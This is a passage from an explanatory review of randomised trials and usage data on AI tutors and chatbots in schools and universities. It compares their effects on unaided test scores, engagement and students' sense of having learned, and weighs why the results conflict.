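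When pupils did write, they mostly gave one- or two-word answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicked on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on the exercise page, but there was no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a "keen, engaged student", but that most students did not use it as a good tutor.

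A tutor's patience and privacy are evidently not enough to make most pupils ask for help. Some may not have known what to ask, as Nelson-Le Gall's account of struggling learners suggests. Others may have asked the teacher in the room, or made a careless slip they could correct themselves.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports more regular use of Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. About 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26, and half solved at least two problems a week. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher in English, Spanish and other languages. Jing Liu, a University of Maryland researcher who studied Goblins, suspects that the talking avatar helped it reach pupils who are often hard to engage. If so, these pupils may have liked a tutor that reminded them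 of someone they knew. Still, two problems a week is very little practice, and only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week or more.

Pupils who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end maths test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. At Arizona State, by contrast, students who had two or more conversations with the tutor in a module earned nearly identical grades to those who had one or none.

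Neither comparison isolates the tutor's effect, and the two may be biased in opposite directions. Heavy users of Goblins were pupils who solved more problems. They may have been more motivated to begin with, which would make the tutor look more helpful than it was. Heavy users at Arizona State were students who asked for more help, often because they were struggling, which could hide a real benefit.

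## What randomised trials show about learning

The Goblins and Arizona State studies compared heavy and light users, so they cannot separate a tutor's effect from differences between the students. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the tutor at random. With enough students, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a later difference in results probably comes from the tutor. Students also have to take the final test without AI, because a test taken with it measures what a student and a chatbot can do together.

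### Better practice, worse exams

An early trial with GPT-4, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), is still widely cited as a warning. Nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics in three groups. One group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

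According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly. The harm to test scores largely disappeared in this group, but their scores did not rise by a similar amount.

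Many pupils with GPT Base used it to get answers. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes pupils copying the chatbot's answers, some of them flawed, onto their practice sheets. Current models rarely make mistakes in school mathematics, so flawed answers may no longer be a problem, but pupils can copy correct ones just as easily. *Generative AI can harm learning*, a Stanford summary of the trial, says that pupils who succeeded in using GPT-4 as a "crutch" did worse on their own.

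The comparison between the two chatbots is the most useful part of the trial, because both ran on GPT-4 and assignment was random. However, the teachers' input may also have made GPT Tutor more accurate, so the comparison does not show that hints alone caused the difference in results.

Pupils with GPT Base learned less, but according to PsyPost they felt they had learned just as much. A survey at the end of the practice sessions would therefore not have detected the harm.

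### A university assistant that few students used

The University of Maryland tested its own AI assistant in autumn 2025 before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from English to biology. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the assistant. It ran on GPT-4o, answered from materials the instructor selected and was available around the clock.

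*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the AI assistant. When the researchers also included courses that were only similar, the gap was 0.29 standard deviations and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The abstract gave only the 0.37 figure.

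Students with the assistant were also active on the course website on fewer days (a drop of 0.51 standard deviations) and participated much less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments (a drop of 0.90 standard deviations). The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced other learning activities. Asking it about a deadline instead of looking it up is harmless, but skipping quizzes is more worrying. In the courses with the assistant, students who used it were also more likely than non-users to say they had asked their instructor fewer questions about the material. This fits the concern that chatbots draw students away from teachers, but the comparison was not randomised because students chose whether to use the assistant.

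The difficulty with this explanation is that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and some 40% of those had just one session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such large effects are not believable when so few students used the tool. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the assistant had affected only the students who used it, and 15% did so in the same-course sections too, their grades would have had to fall by:

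0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

That would move a typical student to roughly the bottom 1% of the class. The drop in online participation would have to be even larger, at 6 standard deviations.

The assistant could have affected students who never opened it. Instructors might have changed how they taught, or students might have taken an official AI assistant as permission to use ChatGPT for coursework. The result could also be due to chance, because the trial had thousands of students but only 30 instructors, and one instructor who marked strictly or set few online quizzes would affect a whole class. Statistical tests can allow for this, but they are less reliable with so few instructors.

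The trial also provides little evidence about patient, step-by-step tutoring. Instructors could switch the assistant to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11% involved practice or test preparation and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

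Jennifer King Rice, Maryland's provost and a co-author of the paper, said "we don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university has put the wider launch on hold. The trial gives the university good reason not to expect better grades just from making an assistant available, but it is weak evidence that using one harms learning.

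### Gains from a single study session

In other trials, students learned more with a chatbot that would do whatever they asked. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran supervised sessions with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. In half the sessions, students were allowed to use AI and had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open on their computers. Everyone then took a short unaided test, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay.

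On the first test, students who had been allowed to use AI answered about 63% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the others, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 percentage points ahead, which was also 0.27 standard deviations because scores on the second test were less spread out. About a third of the students allowed to use AI did not use the ChatGPT account provided. If access made no difference to the scores of those students, the gain on the first test for students who used AI because they were allowed to was about 0.40 standard deviations.

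Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain on that test. The students' lead a week later also suggests that most of the learning was real.

How students used AI seemed to matter. About half of the users mainly asked ChatGPT for explanations, and about a third had it do the work for them. This division is much like Nelson-Le Gall's between instrumental and executive help-seeking. In the first session, the students who had ChatGPT do the work wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than students without AI, but they had no advantage when writing unaided a week later. Those who had mainly asked for explanations did almost no better than students without AI on the first essay and 0.22 standard deviations better on the second, although that estimate is imprecise.

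On the second test, students who had asked ChatGPT for explanations gained 0.29 and those who had it do the work gained 0.19, a difference too small to rely on. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning.

Students with AI access spent as long on the task as those without it, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They had little else to do in the laboratory. Contractor and Reyes point out that many students use AI to save time in ordinary coursework, and that a student who learns faster but stops sooner may learn less overall.

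### Constant access or a delay

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested constant access directly in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. In a Berlin laboratory in February 2025, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, a second also had a GPT-4 tutor from the start, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. All then took an unaided test and were paid a small amount for each correct answer.

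The researchers had predicted that students would do better if they had to read first, but students with constant access to the tutor scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 higher than the textbook group, which was not statistically significant. The gap of 0.21 between the two tutor groups (*p* = 0.066) suggests that the delay lowered scores, but the evidence is not firm.

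Students with constant access to the tutor still read the textbook, for nearly six minutes on average before sending their first question, and asked more as the session went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues suggest that students learn better if they can clear up confusion when it arises. That is a good argument for keeping a tutor available at least while a student is studying.

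The students in Berlin, however, had no homework for the tutor to do. They could ask it to summarise the chapter, but they still had to remember the material for the test. The Turkish pupils had practice problems, which GPT Base would solve on request. The restrictions also differed, as students in Berlin had to wait for the tutor, while GPT Tutor in Turkey was available throughout practice but limited to hints.

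The trials also differ in who benefited. In Berlin, the gains were concentrated among students who had done worse on an earlier test and among those less inclined to procrastinate. At Middlebury, students in the lowest quarter for grades or admissions-test scores gained almost nothing. Both sets of results come from dividing a few hundred students into smaller groups, so neither is reliable enough to show whether AI tutors narrow or widen achievement gaps.

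### Tutors designed for teaching

The largest gains come from a Harvard trial reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Kelly Miller, the physicist who uses a custom AI tutor, worked on the trial, which compared college students who learned material from a purpose-built AI tutor with students who learned it in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of mainly listening. According to Hoodline (2026), students who used the tutor scored between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations higher on the test afterwards, several times the gains at Middlebury and in Berlin.

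This was a demanding comparison, because active learning is a well-regarded way to teach. But the tutor and the class differed in more than the use of AI. For example, students can go at their own pace with a tutor, which is hard in a class. Researchers could measure how much the chatbot itself contributed by comparing it with the same lesson online without a chatbot.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM trial in British schools, made a closer comparison. In May and June 2025, its 165 pupils worked through short mathematics units. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, they received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor or a supervised chat with LearnLM. The LearnLM team then looked at how pupils did on the same question, and later on the first question of the next unit:

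| Help received | Same question correct | Next topic correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over written hints was almost 28 percentage points on the question the pupil had just discussed, but only 10 on the next topic. Much of the immediate success evidently did not carry over to new work. A tutoring company that reported only how often pupils corrected a mistake would greatly overstate how much they had learned.

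LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The result also comes from an AI tutor working with a person. Without the human tutors' edits, pupils might have lost patience with LearnLM's questions.

### Encouraging use and teaching students how

Universities cannot ensure that students use a tutor well just by making it available. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested two ways of influencing students in an econometrics course in Chile in late 2025. Gallegos had built a tutor for the course on ChatGPT, using ten semesters of teaching materials. About 300 students took part in each of two trials, all with access to the tutor.

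Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three messages encouraging them to try the tutor. The share who used it rose by 11 percentage points, from about half, but midterm grades rose by only 0.05 standard deviations. Before the final exam, Gallegos randomly chose about half of the students to receive three emails on using the tutor to learn. The emails recommended working step by step, suggested prompts for practice questions and feedback, and told students to verify the answers.

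This guidance raised final-exam grades by 0.22 standard deviations and the pass rate by 13 percentage points, from 65%. Students did better on open-response questions, where they had to show their reasoning, but not on multiple-choice ones. These results may understate the benefit of the guidance, because about a third of the students who were not meant to receive it said they had seen it.

The two trials may differ less than their results suggest. Allowing for chance, the encouragement before the midterm could have had an effect anywhere from −0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations, which includes the 0.22 from the guidance. The exams also differed, and students had more reason to work for the final. Still, the evidence indicates that a few emails on how to study with a tutor can help. Students may also have applied the advice to other chatbots, since 95% of those not sent the emails already used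 AI for studying.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found that access to a course-specific tutor had no significant effect on students' interest, confidence or performance in an introductory marketing course. Students who used the tutor more did no better than those who used it less.

### Tailored and generic chatbots

A tutor that fits the curriculum may at least lead more pupils to finish their work. In a draft paper, *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) report on 2,440 secondary pupils in Flanders who studied income tax in early 2025. One group followed the usual materials, another had a generic chatbot with general information on taxation, and a third had a tailored chatbot that drew on the Belgian tax code and adapted to pupils' answers. The tailored chatbot raised the share who finished by an estimated 9.7 percentage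 points, while the generic one lowered it by an estimated 5.0.

These figures should be read with caution because the sources disagree. One passage of the draft puts completion at 23.8% with the generic chatbot and 19.3% with the usual materials, which would mean that the generic chatbot helped. The draft also gives two figures for the tailored chatbot's effect on immediate test scores, 0.06 and 0.036 standard deviations. The trial's registry entry, *The Tailoring Premium*, reports an effect of 0.126 standard deviations on those scores and 13.2 points on completion.

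Only about a quarter of the pupils took the test at the end. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte assumed that all the others had learned nothing, and called this a conservative choice. But it favours whichever group has more finishers. Suppose that every pupil who finished gained 0.37 standard deviations, whatever materials they had used. The extra finishers in the tailored group would then be enough to produce the smaller estimate:

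0.097 × 0.37 ≈ 0.036 standard deviations

The trial gives some evidence that tailoring the chatbot keeps pupils working, but little that it helps them learn more from the work they do.

### Feeling that one has learned

Students have a false sense of understanding when they believe they have learned something they cannot do or explain unaided. AI tutors can encourage this because students judge their learning partly by how smoothly the work goes. A clear explanation is easy to follow, and a solved problem looks like progress even if the chatbot supplied the difficult step.

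In a small comparison at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Christian Rojas taught two sections of an economics course with the same lectures, assignments and exams. He encouraged the 29 students in one section to use AI tools and gave them guidance, but barred the 28 in the other from using AI. UMass Amherst reports that engagement and confidence rose with AI, but exam scores and final grades did not measurably differ. In Rojas's own account, *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, the students in the AI section also rated the teaching more highly and spent less time on the course outside class.

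Anyone who asked only the students would probably have concluded that the AI section had learned more. Their higher confidence was not necessarily misplaced, since students who had underrated themselves could have become more realistic. A comparison this small would also usually miss an exam-score difference of less than about 0.7 standard deviations. With only one class in each condition, the two groups may also have differed from the start.

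In the Berlin trial, having the tutor raised students' estimates of their own scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, whether or not they had to wait for it. Actual scores clearly rose only among students with constant access. Those who had to wait improved much less, but they were the only group to enjoy studying significantly more than students with just the textbook.

Students were also unreliable judges of how best to use the tutor. On average, they thought a student should read for 15 to 17 minutes before turning to it, but the group that did best started asking questions after about six minutes.

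Students at Middlebury were better judges of AI's effect. Those who had been allowed AI estimated that it had raised their scores by 3.8 percentage points on average, close to the 5.1 that Contractor and Reyes measured. Students who had not been allowed AI expected that it would have raised theirs by 25 points. Using ChatGPT for the task seems to have made expectations more realistic. But an accurate average does not show that each student knew whether AI had helped, because individual errors can cancel out.

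Students with AI also rated their own knowledge no higher than the others did, although they scored better on the test. In Turkey, by contrast, pupils learned less without noticing. The Turkish pupils had seen themselves get more practice problems right, which may have reassured them. The Middlebury students were writing an essay and had no running score that could mislead them.

These trials support the physics students' worry that help from a language model can leave them with false confidence, but do not show that it usually does. Students can check their understanding before an exam by closing the chat and trying a new problem.

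### Why the trials disagree

The main trials differ in several ways that could affect learning:

| Trial | Tutor and access | Duration | Supervision | Unaided test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT Base gave answers; GPT Tutor gave hints | School practice sessions | In school | Mathematics test | 17% lower with GPT Base; harm largely avoided with GPT Tutor |
| Liu and colleagues | Course assistant, always available | One semester | Students used it on their own | No common test; course grades | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course |
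| Contractor and Reyes | Ordinary ChatGPT | Up to 35 minutes | Staff in the room | Same day and a week later | +0.27 SD both times |
| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook tutor, from the start or after a delay | 25 minutes | Staff in the room | Same day | +0.34 SD from the start; +0.13 SD after a delay (not significant) |
| *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* | Purpose-built physics tutor | Physics lessons | Structure built into the tutor | After the lesson | +0.73 to +1.3 SD |
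| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | LearnLM chat after a mistake | Short chats, May to June | A human checked every message | First question on the next topic | 10 points above written hints |
| Gallegos | Course tutor, always available, with emails on how to use it | Run-up to the final exam | Students used it on their own | Final exam | +0.22 SD from the emails |
| Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte | Chatbot tailored to the curriculum | One school module | In school | Online test, which a quarter finished | About +0.04 to +0.06 SD |

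SD stands for standard deviations. The effects are not directly comparable because some trials compared the tutor with no AI, while others compared it with a class, written hints or the same tutor without the advice.

The best-supported explanation for the conflict is that learning suffers when a chatbot does the practice for the student. The Turkish trial tested this most directly. Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern when they compared 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but losses often came from settings where AI could do the learner's practice. They also cite research by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The exam losses were concentrated among students who finished homework unusually fast and scored highly on it.

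Supervision and fixed study time probably matter for the same reason. Students at Middlebury and in Berlin could not leave early, so they could put any effort the tutor saved into more reading, while a student at home can spend the saved time on something else. But a good tutor can also slow students down. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of mathematics practice with more than 6,000 American middle schoolers. Pupils with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered a larger share of them correctly.

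The result also depends on what the comparison group used. In the Turkish trial, that group practised without AI. By autumn 2025, students without a course tutor could still use ChatGPT, so the Maryland trial measured the effect of adding one more assistant. When such a trial finds no gain, the course tutor may be ineffective or may just be no better than the chatbots students already use.

More capable models could improve or worsen these results. Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which made mistakes that the models of late 2026 would avoid, so students who want explanations should learn more from a current model. But students who want their homework done can now have a model do almost all of it, and may learn less as a result.

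Like the experiments with planted errors, these trials did not vary whether students felt judged, so they cannot show how much of any gain came from feeling free to ask. There is also little direct evidence on constant access, because only the Berlin trial varied when the same tutor was available, and it did so for ten minutes. That is very different from being able to ask for help at midnight before a deadline, when a student has more need of an explanation but also more reason to ask for the answer.
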